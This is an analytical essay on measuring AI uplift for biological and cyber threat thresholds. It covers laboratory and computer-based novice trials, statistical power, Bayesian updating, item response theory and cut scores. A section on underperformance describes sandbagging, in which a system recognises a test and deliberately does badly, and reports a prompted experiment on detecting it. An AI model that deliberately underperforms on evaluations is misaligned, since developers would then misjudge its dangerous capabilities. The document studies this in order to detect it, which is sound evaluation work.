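*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on measuring uplift in harmful tasks, recommends a third condition in which the AI system attempts the tasks alone. If it does as well as the assisted people, they may just be passing on its answers. Researchers can easily add this condition when the tasks are done on a computer, but not when they require physical lab work.

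### A trial in a physical laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Its 153 participants were novices recruited in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The trial ran from June to August 2025 and had 39 four-hour sessions, so each participant could spend up to 156 hours in the laboratory.

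The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Together they model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues gave participants a goal for each task but no protocol, so participants had to work out a method and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked.

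All participants had four hours of training in using AI systems before Hong and colleagues assigned them to an arm. The 76 people in the control arm could use search engines, videos, databases and textbooks, but not AI systems. The 77 people in the AI arm could use these resources and the leading systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content.

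Participants knew which arm they were in, but the scorers did not. Participants submitted samples under secret codes, and two coordinators who had no part in the scoring mixed the samples from both arms. This makes biased scoring an unlikely explanation for the results. Differences in motivation remain a possible explanation, since knowing their arm may have led some participants to work harder or give up sooner.

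The main outcome was completing the core workflow, meaning cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the control arm (6.6%) did so. The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The uplift as a difference in rates is −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9.

With only nine completions in total, two more in the AI arm would have moved the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. Success on individual tasks was also concentrated among a few capable or persistent people. In the control arm, 18% completed DNA assembly and 12% completed virus production. If success on the two tasks were unrelated, only about two of the 76 people would have completed both, but at least five did.

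### Completion, milestones and steps

Hong and colleagues also recorded whether each participant reached an intermediate milestone in each task. The table compares the milestones with full completion, giving the AI arm first in each pair. Some completion rates are calculated from the published differences and ratios.

| Task | Reached milestone | Ratio | Completed task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
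| Cell culture | 75.3% and 64.5% | 1.17 | 68.8% and 55.3% | 1.25 |
| DNA assembly | 28.6% and 23.7% | 1.21 | 15.6% and 18.4% | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 13.0% and 13.2% | 0.99 | 18.2% and 11.8% | 1.54 |
| RNA measurement | 18.2% and 9.2% | 1.97 | 10.4% and 6.6% | 1.58 |

For DNA assembly, the AI arm is ahead if the observable is the milestone and behind if it is completion. The opposite happens for virus production. None of these differences is statistically significant, so the reversals may be due to chance, but an evaluator who reported only one observable could easily reach a different conclusion.

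In the virus production row, more people in the AI arm completed the task (14) than reached its milestone (10). The milestone measured a different property of the sample. Hong and colleagues had also relaxed the completion criterion after the trial, because participants had received too little material to meet the original one. They did so before they knew which samples came from which arm. The change seems reasonable, but it means an analyst can't treat this milestone as partial success.

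The most detailed observable divides the last four tasks into 22 steps. A higher proportion of the AI arm reached every step except the final step of DNA assembly. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry over. Hong and colleagues allowed for this by analysing the furthest step each person reached. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that access to AI helped people get further.

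Some steps also require little laboratory skill. The first step is to report having started, and in three of the tasks the second is to request materials, correct or not. For DNA assembly, the AI arm submitted its first requests sooner than the control arm but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. An AI system that encourages people to start would improve results on the early steps without improving people's chances of finishing. Starting could still matter to a threat model, since someone who never starts can't succeed.

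The clearest benefit was in cell culture, where the AI arm succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI arm and 62.5% of the control arm completed the task, a statistically significant difference. Across all participants, the difference narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059). The analysis of all participants is more reliable, because a person's arm could have affected their attendance. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests.

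### How large an effect the trial could detect

The result for the core workflow was not statistically significant. This could mean that the AI systems didn't help much or that the trial was too small to detect the effect. Statistical power, the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size, helps distinguish these explanations. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were far lower, so the trial had much less power than they expected.

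Suppose that access to AI doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. With 77 people per arm, the standard error of the difference is about 4.8 percentage points, so a one-sided test at the 5% level needs an observed difference of about 1.645 × 4.8, or 7.9 points. The true difference is only 6.6 points, so the trial would detect the doubling about 39% of the time. This calculation uses a normal approximation. Hong and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative with small counts, and a standard correction for this lowers the power to about 30%. Their own estimate is about 36% for a doubling of the odds.

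By the same approximation, a study would need about 250 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, and about 440 for a 95% chance. Few organisations could give that many novices eight weeks in a laboratory.

But the trial was large enough to detect a fivefold increase. If the true rates had been 6.6% and 33%, its power would have been about 99%. The upper end of the confidence interval, 2.62, is also well below 5. Whether the trial was too small therefore depends on how much help counts as "meaningful", which OpenAI's threshold doesn't define. The trial is good evidence against a fivefold or tenfold increase in novices' success on these tasks, but it can't exclude a doubling.

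Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend treating non-significant results this way, by choosing the smallest effect that would matter for safety, aiming for 95% power to detect it, and testing whether the data exclude it. Their example is a fivefold increase, which suits Hong's trial, but they don't defend this figure. At a baseline of 6.6%, even a doubling would mean one extra success for every 15 novices, so the developer of an AI system with millions of users might reasonably worry about much less than a fivefold increase.

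Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to report uplift as a ratio because it allows comparisons between tasks with different scales. They treat an infinite ratio, where nobody in the control arm succeeds, as a warning that AI has created a new capability. This warning would be unreliable in a small study. If one of ten people succeeds with AI and none of ten succeeds without it, the ratio is infinite, but the single success would have been equally likely to fall in either arm if AI had no effect. The ratio is also limited when the control arm does well. Even if everyone in the AI arm had completed Hong's cell culture task, the ratio would have been only 1.8. Reporting both success rates avoids these problems.

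To try to get more from their data, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model where each task has its own effect but also provides some information about the others. The observed ratio for the core workflow was below 1, but the model estimated 1.32 because the AI arm had done better on most of the individual tasks. For a hypothetical new task of the same kind, the estimate was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (if the model is right, this range contains the true value with 95% probability).

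These estimates are more precise because they use more of the data, but they need an additional warrant, that AI help on one laboratory task is informative about AI help on another. The results for DNA assembly give some reason to doubt it. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after seeing the results, so the 1.4-fold estimate is better treated as a reasonable guess than as the trial's main finding.

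### A study on computers

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built Cybench, found a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices computer-based tasks from eight sets. The sets included the VCT, LAB-Bench, World Class Bio and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, as well as longer tasks that involved programming. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for many of the questions to 13 hours for one virology design task.

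Ten participants, mostly with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, worked on the question sets over two months. They alternated between having access to AI systems and having only the internet, so each person served as their own control. The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds and usually completed one programming task under one condition.

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so when accuracy improves, the odds ratio is larger than the ratio of success rates. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.5.

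The scoring rule may also exaggerate the improvement, because the VCT gives no credit for partly correct answers. Novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, more than five times as much. If each question had five independent statements, these scores would correspond to judging about 55% and 77% of the statements correctly, a ratio of 1.4. Novices with AI still did better when Zhang and colleagues scored how close each answer was to the correct one, so the benefit is real, but its apparent size depends heavily on which observable is used.

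AI systems working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the AI systems scored 49.2%, while assisted novices scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Novices therefore didn't get all the help the AI systems could give, perhaps because they rejected correct answers or asked poor questions. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best AI system alone scored 21.1%.

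Zhang's study provides some evidence about novices' ability to use AI assistance, unlike question sets given only to an AI system. But it leaves much of that ability untested because the question writer has already defined the problem. Around 80% of the participants with AI asked it for direct answers to key questions. A novice can do this with a test question, but someone facing an unexplained laboratory failure first has to decide what to ask.

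Assisted novices also outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert results. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on most sets. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that an assisted novice can replace an expert who has time to think.

AI gave no advantage on only one set, the long virology design task. The control group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues had accidentally left a required section out of the instructions. They had also given both groups the research paper on which the task was based, so participants mainly had to interpret it rather than find it. If their explanation is right, part of the uplift elsewhere came from AI finding information that the control group could not find in time.

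### Why the two results differ

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153, mostly undergraduates | 10 with mainly non-technical backgrounds, 47 with technical ones |
| Comparison | Two randomised arms | The ten alternated between conditions; the others had one each |
| Time available | Up to 156 hours in total | 1.5 to 13 hours per task |
| AI systems | Mid-2025, without safety classifiers | Mid-2025, with safeguards |
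| Work products | Cells, DNA, virus samples, measurements | Selected or written answers, code |
| Success without AI | 6.6% for the core workflow | About 5% overall |
| Odds ratio | 0.78 (calculated) | 4.16 |

The studies used AI systems of similar age, including some of the same ones, so a difference in AI capability probably doesn't explain the gap. Chance could explain some of it. On the odds scale, a rough 95% interval for Hong's core workflow runs from 0.2 to 3.0, which slightly overlaps Zhang's. But if the true effects were equal, a gap this large would arise only about 2% of the time.

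Hong's evidence is mixed on the obvious explanation, that laboratory work needs physical skill, which text can't easily provide. In its favor, participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI system, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like. But AI helped most clearly with cell culture, even though that task also depends on sterile technique and judging cells by eye.

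The DNA assembly task suggests another explanation. The AI systems often gave participants incorrect sequences and materials, so the help was sometimes wrong before any lab work began. Novices may be less likely than experts to notice such errors. Judged by completion rates alone, this kind of failure would look like a lack of laboratory skill. Hong and colleagues could identify it only because they had kept the chat logs.

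Participants may also have used the AI systems poorly. Forty percent of Hong's AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph could help an AI system diagnose a problem. Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship between using AI more and doing better, but struggling participants may ask more questions, which could hide a real benefit.

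Other differences between the studies make it impossible to attribute the gap to physical work alone:

- Completing Hong's core workflow required success on three tasks, while one of Zhang's participants could succeed by answering a single question.
- Some of Zhang's participants had experience in evaluating AI systems or writing prompts, which may have helped them get more from the AI.
- Most of the people who answered Zhang's written questions received hourly pay with no reward for performance. Hong's participants also received a bonus for completing the study.
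- The ten people who worked on the question sets produced most of the answers, so their individual habits could affect the results considerably.
- The safeguards in Zhang's study could have reduced the uplift. However, almost 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of having difficulty with them.

In a cleaner comparison, the same novices would diagnose a laboratory problem on paper and then fix it at the bench, and some of them would have AI for both tasks. If AI improved the diagnoses but not the repairs, the obstacle would be carrying out the advice.

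### Choosing the control group

Both studies compared AI systems with the internet alone. The internet-only control is close to OpenAI's 2021 baseline, although the internet of 2025 has newer videos and protocols, and probably some text written by AI. To measure what a new system adds to existing ones, a developer would need a control arm with an older AI system.

Hong's control arm was also more isolated than many real novices would be. Participants could read online forums but not post questions, and they couldn't use email or messaging to ask for help. The same rules applied to the AI arm, but they probably hindered the control arm more, because an AI system can answer many of the questions that people would otherwise ask each other. The restriction could therefore make the uplift look larger than it would be outside the trial. However, someone planning an attack might avoid asking strangers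 for help, so the restriction may suit the threat model.

Keeping the control arm from using AI is also difficult. Hong and colleagues blocked AI on the devices and the network, but four people in the control arm still reported using it occasionally. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. In Zhang's study, participants had to switch to a plain web search to avoid the AI summaries in Google's results. If control participants secretly use AI, the measured uplift shrinks, which matters most when a developer is trying to show that a system provides little uplift.

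A test of Anthropic's CB-2 threshold would need to compare the AI with a human specialist rather than with the internet. Neither study had the further arm this requires, in which a team works with a specialist instead of the AI.

### Cyber uplift

Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations in which people used AI systems for potentially harmful tasks. Only one, by Meta, concerns cyber security. Meta asked 62 of its own volunteers to attempt a security challenge with and without Llama 3, an AI system from 2024, and found no significant difference in completion. There is therefore very little evidence here about cyber uplift, and almost none about current systems.

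The other eight evaluations, four of which have no sample size in the table, cover biological, chemical and related threats. They include Anthropic's trials of planning how to acquire bioweapons. Cyber therefore has the least evidence from people, although OpenAI's High cyber threshold can be read as a claim about uplift to small organisations.

The capture-the-flag results can't fill this gap because they don't include a group of experts working without AI, which would be needed to measure how much the AI helped. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o with human experts carrying out its suggestions and with an agent in their place. This comparison indicates what the experts added to the AI system.

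A cyber uplift study would have some advantages over a laboratory trial. The task can be much closer to the harmful one, since researchers can build a practice network that runs the same software as a real network. The AI system can also attempt the whole task alone, which provides the third condition that Vaccaro and colleagues want. If it succeeds as often alone as with people, the developer can concentrate on autonomous capability.

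The main difficulty would be sample size. If the threshold concerns small organisations, the test-taker is a team, so ten people working in two teams provide only two results. With five teams per arm, if no team without AI succeeded, four of the five teams with AI would have to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant by Fisher's exact test. Researchers could learn more from each team by also recording how long each stage took and how much expert attention it needed. Those observables would suit OpenAI's threshold, which is about removing bottlenecks, but time savings are useful evidence only if time had been limiting the team's attacks.

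### Novices, experts and later AI systems

For novices, Hong and colleagues provide direct evidence on three entries in the proficiency model for the High biology threshold: laboratory technique, troubleshooting and use of assistance. They provide partial evidence on magnification and acquisition, with the evidence on acquisition limited to how participants chose their materials. Participants did not have to buy anything, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so a real attempt would probably succeed less often than the trial suggests. The uplift from AI could be smaller than in the trial, but it could also be larger, because AI might be especially helpful with the planning and purchasing that the trial left out.

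The harmless tasks also need a warrant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest rating tasks on features such as complexity, the tools required and the time they take, then testing whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. This would make the warrant explicit, but their standard of proof is inconsistent. In one place they ask for a proxy that explains more than 25% of the variation, and in another for a correlation of at least 0.25, which could explain as little as about 6%. Researchers also can't measure uplift on the most dangerous tasks, so the inference to those tasks would still depend on similarity.

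The results from Zhang and colleagues support a narrower claim, that AI systems from 2025 helped novices answer difficult biology questions and complete some computational tasks. This is relevant to planning and diagnosing problems, but it does not justify multiplying a novice's chance of laboratory success by three or four.

Neither study measured uplift for experts. The experts in Zhang's study worked without AI, so their scores are a reference point for the novices' scores. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise incorrect advice and ask better questions, which could make AI more useful to them than to novices. But experts have less to gain from help with routine work. Evidence about the Critical biology threshold, which includes helping an expert develop a new threat, would have to come from trials with experts.

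Both studies also tested AI systems that are now more than a year old. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial by Hong and colleagues, who finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026. They warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. Some of the obstacles they found could disappear even if novices became no more skilled. For example, a newer AI system that gives correct DNA sequences would remove one of the main problems in the assembly task.

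A finding of little uplift therefore goes out of date sooner than a finding of large uplift. If an AI system substantially helps novices compared with the tools of 2021, a more capable successor with similar safeguards probably will too, but the successor to a system that doesn't help might still do so. The exception is when later studies use a newer baseline. A control arm with last year's AI system may do almost as well as an arm with this year's, so the measured uplift could fall even as novices become more capable.

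Vaccaro and colleagues propose forecasting the uplift of new systems from their benchmark scores and using human trials only as occasional checks. Until someone tests these forecasts, Hong's trial is best used to rule out large uplift from the AI systems of mid-2025. A developer who cites it to show that a newer system stays below a threshold needs separate evidence that the newer system is no more useful to a novice in the lab than those systems were.

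## Getting from scores to a capability level

The evaluations described so far produce percentages, flags and success rates. To decide whether an AI system has reached a threshold, a developer has to turn these results into a judgment about how likely the system is to have the capability. The measurement model is the rule for doing this, and developers rarely publish one. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's system card for o1, which reports many measurements of biological capability but doesn't translate them into real-world risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that developers generally treat their cyber thresholds as yes-or-no cut-offs, without probabilities.

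### Updating on a pass or a fail

Bayes' theorem provides the missing rule if the developer can estimate three probabilities. As an illustration, suppose that before testing, a developer estimates a 10% chance that a new system has reached a biology threshold. Suppose also that systems that have reached it pass a particular question set 95% of the time, and that systems that haven't reached it pass 70% of the time, because many of them can answer a lot of biology questions without being able to help anyone build a weapon.

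Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be capable, and 95 of these would pass. Of the 900 incapable systems, 630 would pass. Only 95 of the 725 passing systems would be capable, so a pass raises the developer's belief that a system is capable from 10% to only about 13%. Of the 275 failing systems, 5 would be capable, so a fail lowers that belief to about 1.8%.

The new odds that a system is capable are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result for a capable system divided by its probability for an incapable one. The ratio for a pass is 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, so a pass changes the odds little. The ratio for a fail is 0.05/0.30, or one sixth, so a fail lowers them much more. Question sets like this one are therefore better at ruling out capability than at confirming it, because capable systems rarely fail but many incapable ones pass.

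The table compares this question set with three other tests, again with invented figures and a starting belief of 10%.

| Test | Capable systems that pass | Incapable systems that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | 95% | 70% | 13% | 1.8% |
| Same set, with capable systems often underperforming | 80% | 70% | 11% | 6.9% |
| Saturated question set | 99% | 97% | 10% | 3.6% |
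| Difficult practical task | 50% | 2% | 74% | 5.4% |

The difficult task can rule the capability in, because incapable systems hardly ever pass it, but it's poor at ruling the capability out, because half of the capable systems fail. In practice, the saturated set does neither, because fewer than 3% of systems fail it. A failure would be informative, but the developer will almost certainly see a pass and learn nothing from it. Ho and Berg found that the publicly described biology benchmarks had all saturated rapidly.

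The result also depends on the starting belief. If the developer had begun at 50%, a fail on the original question set would have left its belief at 14% instead of 1.8%. Starting at 50% might be reasonable for the successor to a system that almost reached the threshold. Readers may disagree about the starting belief, so a developer could publish the two pass rates and let them do the calculation from their own.

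### Poor elicitation and deliberate underperformance

The 1.8% figure depends on the assumption that capable systems fail only 5% of the time. Poor elicitation could make them fail more often, for example if the evaluators' software cuts off answers or the prompts trigger refusals. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

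If these problems raise the failure rate of capable systems to 20%, then 20 capable systems fail alongside the 270 incapable ones, and a fail lowers the belief to about 6.9%. At a failure rate of 30%, capable and incapable systems fail equally often, so a fail leaves the belief unchanged at 10%.

This calculation keeps the failure rate of incapable systems at 30%. That makes sense for deliberate underperformance, since an incapable system has no capability to hide, but poor elicitation would probably make incapable systems fail more often too. If their failure rate rose to 41%, a fail would leave the belief at about 5%, which is lower than 6.9% but still well above 1.8%. A developer who uses a low score to rule out a threshold is therefore also making a claim about how often the procedure would miss a capable system. Saying that the evaluators "tried hard" to elicit the capability is a start,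 but it doesn't provide that rate.

### Combining the stages of an attack

The second gap in the measurement model is the step from scores on separate stages to success at the whole task. Suppose an attack has six stages and the attacker, with an AI system's help, has an 80% chance of succeeding at each. If the stages are independent and the attacker has one attempt at each, the chance of completing all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

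Now suppose a second attacker succeeds at five stages 96% of the time and can't do the sixth at all. The average is still 80%, but the chance of completing the attack is zero. A developer who reported only the average would give both attackers the same score.

Retries have the opposite effect. If the attacker notices each failure at once and can make up to three attempts at every stage at no cost, the chance of passing a stage rises from 80% to 99.2%, and the chance of completing all six rises to about 95%. If the attacker instead discovers a failure only at the end, and can go through the whole sequence three times, the chance of success is about 60%. Neither kind of retry helps if there is a stage the attacker can't do.

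The exploit condition in OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold resembles the case with free retries, since exploit developers can practise in private. The threshold's attack condition is closer to the case with one attempt per stage, because a failure may alert the defenders. If each failure has a 20% chance of ending the attack and the attacker can otherwise keep trying, the chance of completing all six stages is about 75%, compared with 26% if any failure ends the attack.

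OpenAI's High biology threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 fall between the cases of one attempt and free retries. A novice can repeat a failed laboratory step, but each attempt uses time and materials, and a mistake may not show until several steps later. CB-2 resembles the case with an impossible stage, because Anthropic describes scarce expertise as the main barrier. A system could improve every other stage without raising the team's chance of success. OpenAI's High cyber threshold concerns the removal of such bottlenecks. Raising the success rate at the impossible stage from zero to 96% would raise the chance of completing the attack from zero to 78%.

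Independence is a strong assumption because the same attackers may be good at every stage, as a few participants seemed to be in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. In the extreme case, where 80% of attackers succeed at every stage and the rest succeed at none, the chance of completing the attack is 80% instead of 26%. Stage scores also may not be probabilities of success, and most of those in PentestEval are not.

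### Item response theory

The Bayesian example treats the question set as a single test that a system passes or fails. Item response theory (IRT), which psychometricians developed for educational tests, works with the individual questions, or items. It estimates how difficult each item is and how capable each test-taker is from the same table of right and wrong answers. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

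1 / (1 + exp[−*a*(*θ* − *b*)]),

where *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. Discrimination determines how sharply the probability rises around that point. An item with a high value of *a* separates test-takers just above its difficulty from those just below it, while one with a value near zero tells the tester almost nothing.

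Multiple-choice questions need another term, because a test-taker with no ability can still guess correctly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) adds a fixed guessing floor, *c*, which is one divided by the number of options for multiple-choice questions and zero for open-answer questions. The probability of a correct answer becomes *c* plus (1 − *c*) times the expression above.

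These formulas show why ruling out and ruling in are asymmetric. Suppose that a system at the threshold has an ability of 2, a harmless one has an ability of 0, and both questions in the table have a discrimination of 1.5. Each entry shows how one answer changes the odds that the system is at the threshold.

| Question | Correct open answer | Correct answer from four options | Wrong answer, either format |
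|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (*b* = −1) | Multiplies by 1.2 | Multiplies by 1.1 | Divides by 17 |
| Hard (*b* = 2.5) | Multiplies by 14 | Multiplies by 1.8 | Divides by 1.4 |

Correct answers to hard questions can help show that a system has reached a capability threshold, and wrong answers to easy questions can help show that it hasn't. Multiple choice removes most of the value of a correct answer to a hard question, because a system below the threshold can guess it. Wrong answers keep their value, because guessing turns the same share of them into correct answers for systems above and below the threshold, which leaves the ratio of the two error rates unchanged. An evaluator who wants to show that a system has reached the threshold should therefore use hard questions with open answers.

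An item adds *a*²*P*(1 − *P*) to the precision of an ability estimate, where *P* is the probability of a correct answer without guessing. This amount is largest when *P* is 50% and about 25 times smaller when *P* is 99%, so a test full of questions that every system answers correctly gives very little information about any system's ability.

### What the fitted scales have shown

*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND, 2026) used IRT to identify what newer AI systems can do in biology that older ones could not. It found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but that a group of them still discriminates between systems. It also found that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that theory connects to real-world risks.

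An ordinary percentage can hide such gains. Suppose every system solves 80% of the tasks in a benchmark, and a new generation improves from 20% to 60% on the rest. The total score rises only from 84% to 92%, although the new systems solve three times as many of the tasks that still distinguish between systems. But the claim that these tasks are connected to real-world risk is a warrant that still needs backing. IRT can show that a task is hard for AI systems and separates strong ones from weak ones, but not that solving it would help a novice in a laboratory.

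Questions within a single set can also differ greatly in how well they separate stronger systems from weaker ones. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) fitted the two-parameter formula to several safety benchmarks and found that this discrimination varied most among the questions in WMDP-Bio. A percentage score gives all these questions equal weight. Still, on every benchmark, the fitted abilities put systems in nearly the same order as the ordinary scores. IRT is therefore mainly useful here for identifying which questions are most informative.

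Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran a much larger analysis, with 192 AI systems and more than 5,000 items from eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each system's ability on each benchmark, then looked for a smaller number of underlying factors in the 134 systems with complete data. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variance. Systems that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless ones, so an average across the benchmarks would have hidden this trade-off.

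A similar mixture can occur within one benchmark. The research institute Ai2 used BenchMIRT, a tool inspired by IRT, to analyse WildJailbreak, which contains both harmful and harmless prompts. The harmful prompts were more closely associated with safety and the harmless ones with general reasoning. When a biology threshold depends on a benchmark, a high score might reflect knowledge of laboratory work or just good reasoning about any difficult text.

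A fitted ability scale does not yet measure operational capability. Its zero point and units come from the group of systems tested, so an ability of 2 means roughly that a system is two standard deviations above that group's average. Nothing on the scale marks the point where a novice with the system's help could complete a dangerous task. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise say that their factor names summarise which benchmarks correlate, and that using the factors for important safety claims would first require evidence that they predict something outside the tests.

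### Looking for underperformance in the answers

IRT predicts how a system of a given ability should answer each item, so it can also flag suspicious patterns. *Psychometric Principles in Student Assessment* (Mislevy, Wilson and colleagues, 2002) describes a student called Richard who scores 70, 75 and 10 on three equivalent tests. Ordinary measurement error would produce such a pattern less than once in a billion times. We can't tell from the scores what happened, but they are a good reason not to interpret Richard's average in the usual way.

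Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried a check of this kind, called person-fit, on AI systems. They told the systems to behave with maximum caution because the systems were under evaluation. The instruction applied to every question in some runs, and in others only to one category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 10%, the check caught 90% of the runs limited to one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs in which the system changed its behaviour on every question, because such a system looks like an ordinary one with a different level of ability. Comparing a new ability estimate with an earlier one for the same system caught 84% of these runs.

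This is encouraging, but it doesn't solve the problem for threshold evaluations. A new system has no earlier results to compare with, so a developer can't use the most effective check for uniform underperformance when first testing it. The experiment also made systems appear safer, while a threshold evaluation has to detect a system that appears less capable than it is. Finally, the systems were following a prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that a system that had learned to hide its behaviour could be harder to catch.

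### Setting the cut score

"Passing" an evaluation means reaching a cut score, which educational testers have several ways to choose. In the Angoff method, a panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to pass. Each expert estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The experts' estimates are averaged for each question, and the sum of those averages is the cut score. For example, if the estimates average 70% on a 100-question test, candidates need 70 correct answers.

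In the bookmark method, the panel receives the questions in order of difficulty, often estimated with IRT, and marks the point where the borderline candidate would start to struggle. Testers can also give the test to one group known to be competent and another known not to be, then choose the score that best separates them. All these methods start from an idea of what the test-taker must be able to do outside the test.

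AI evaluators often compare the system with human experts instead. This is convenient and gives a score some meaning, but it doesn't describe a borderline case. Nobody has shown that a system that barely outscores the average virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test gives novices just enough help to count as "meaningful". The score at which help becomes meaningful could be far lower or far higher. Uplift studies could eventually supply the two contrasting groups, systems that helped people substantially and systems that didn't, but there are too few studies so far.

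Some developers have put numbers in their thresholds. Jackson and colleagues cite the AI company Magic, whose threshold includes a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's costs, and Meta, which refers to software flaws that would take human experts a month or more to find. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework proposed a more than twofold time saving on important cyber tasks, but OpenAI later removed this figure. These numbers would make a panel's work easier by clarifying what a borderline system would do, but a developer still has to find out what such a system would score.

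The right cut score also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that failing to apply safeguards to a capable system is 20 times as bad as applying them unnecessarily. The developer should then apply safeguards whenever the chance that the system is capable exceeds 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. In the earlier example, a fail lowered that chance to 1.8%, so the developer could go without safeguards. Under a different assumption about elicitation, in which capable systems fail 20% of the time, the same score leaves the chance at 6.9%, and the developer should apply them. A pass would not change the decision, because the starting chance of 10% already justified safeguards.

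### Reliability near the cut

Reliability is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between test-takers rather than error. In one example by Mislevy and colleagues, students' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and measurement error has a standard deviation of 5, so the reliability is 10²/(10² + 5²), or 0.8. Even at that reliability, a student whose true score is 3 points above the cut would fail about 27% of the time, while one 15 points above it would almost never fail. A developer making a threshold decision needs to know how accurate the test is near the cut, which an overall reliability figure doesn't show.

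Repeating a test several times can reveal random error, but not a mistake in the software that affects every run. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examines such mistakes in eight cyber benchmarks, which contain 48,662 questions on subjects such as security knowledge, software flaws and the identification of attackers. The researchers tested ten AI systems and traced each score through the pipeline, from the dataset and prompt to the program that extracts the answer and calculates the total.

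Berriche and colleagues found 15 recurring problems, and a single choice could change a system's score by more than 80 percentage points. In one benchmark, the software stopped each response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break while still reasoning, so the software recorded an empty answer. Fixing this raised the system's score by 85.9 points. When they standardised the pipeline as far as the tasks allowed, nine of the ten systems moved by at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark.

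Changing the method for extracting answers shifted one system's score by almost 80 points, but the median shift was 1.3 points. Rare large errors are still the main concern when an evaluator is trying to rule out a threshold. In the Bayesian example, a fault that made about one in six capable systems fail would raise the failure rate for capable systems from 5% to 20%. An evaluator can find many such faults by counting the empty or unreadable answers.

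The audit also gives a reason not to count each additional benchmark score as new evidence. A single underlying dimension explained about 95% of the variation across the 23 tasks. This may partly reflect the choice of systems, which ranged from small specialised ones to GPT-5.4. Even so, several low scores from similar question sets may provide little more evidence than one. The audit covered question-based benchmarks, so these figures may not apply to capture-the-flag suites. Scores on those suites also depend on software settings and time limits.

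### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can combine pieces of evidence that aren't independent. It is a diagram in which each node is a variable, such as whether a system has a capability, and each arrow means that one variable affects the probability of another. When the analyst enters an observation at one node, the network updates the probabilities at the others.

A small network shows why this helps. Suppose a new system takes two different question sets, each with the pass rates from the first example. A faulty set-up affects 16% of systems, whether or not they are capable, and makes them fail both sets. In the network, capability and the set-up each have arrows to both results.

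If the set-up could not be faulty, two failures would lower the probability that the system is capable from 10% to 0.3%. If it could be, one failure lowers that probability to 5.2%, but a second raises it to 7.1%. Even incapable systems usually pass these question sets, so two failures in a row suggest that the set-up is faulty, and the probability of a fault rises from 16% to about 70%. If the evaluators then check the set-up thoroughly and find no fault, the probability that the system is capable falls to 0.3%. Checking the set-up is therefore much more useful than running a third question set.

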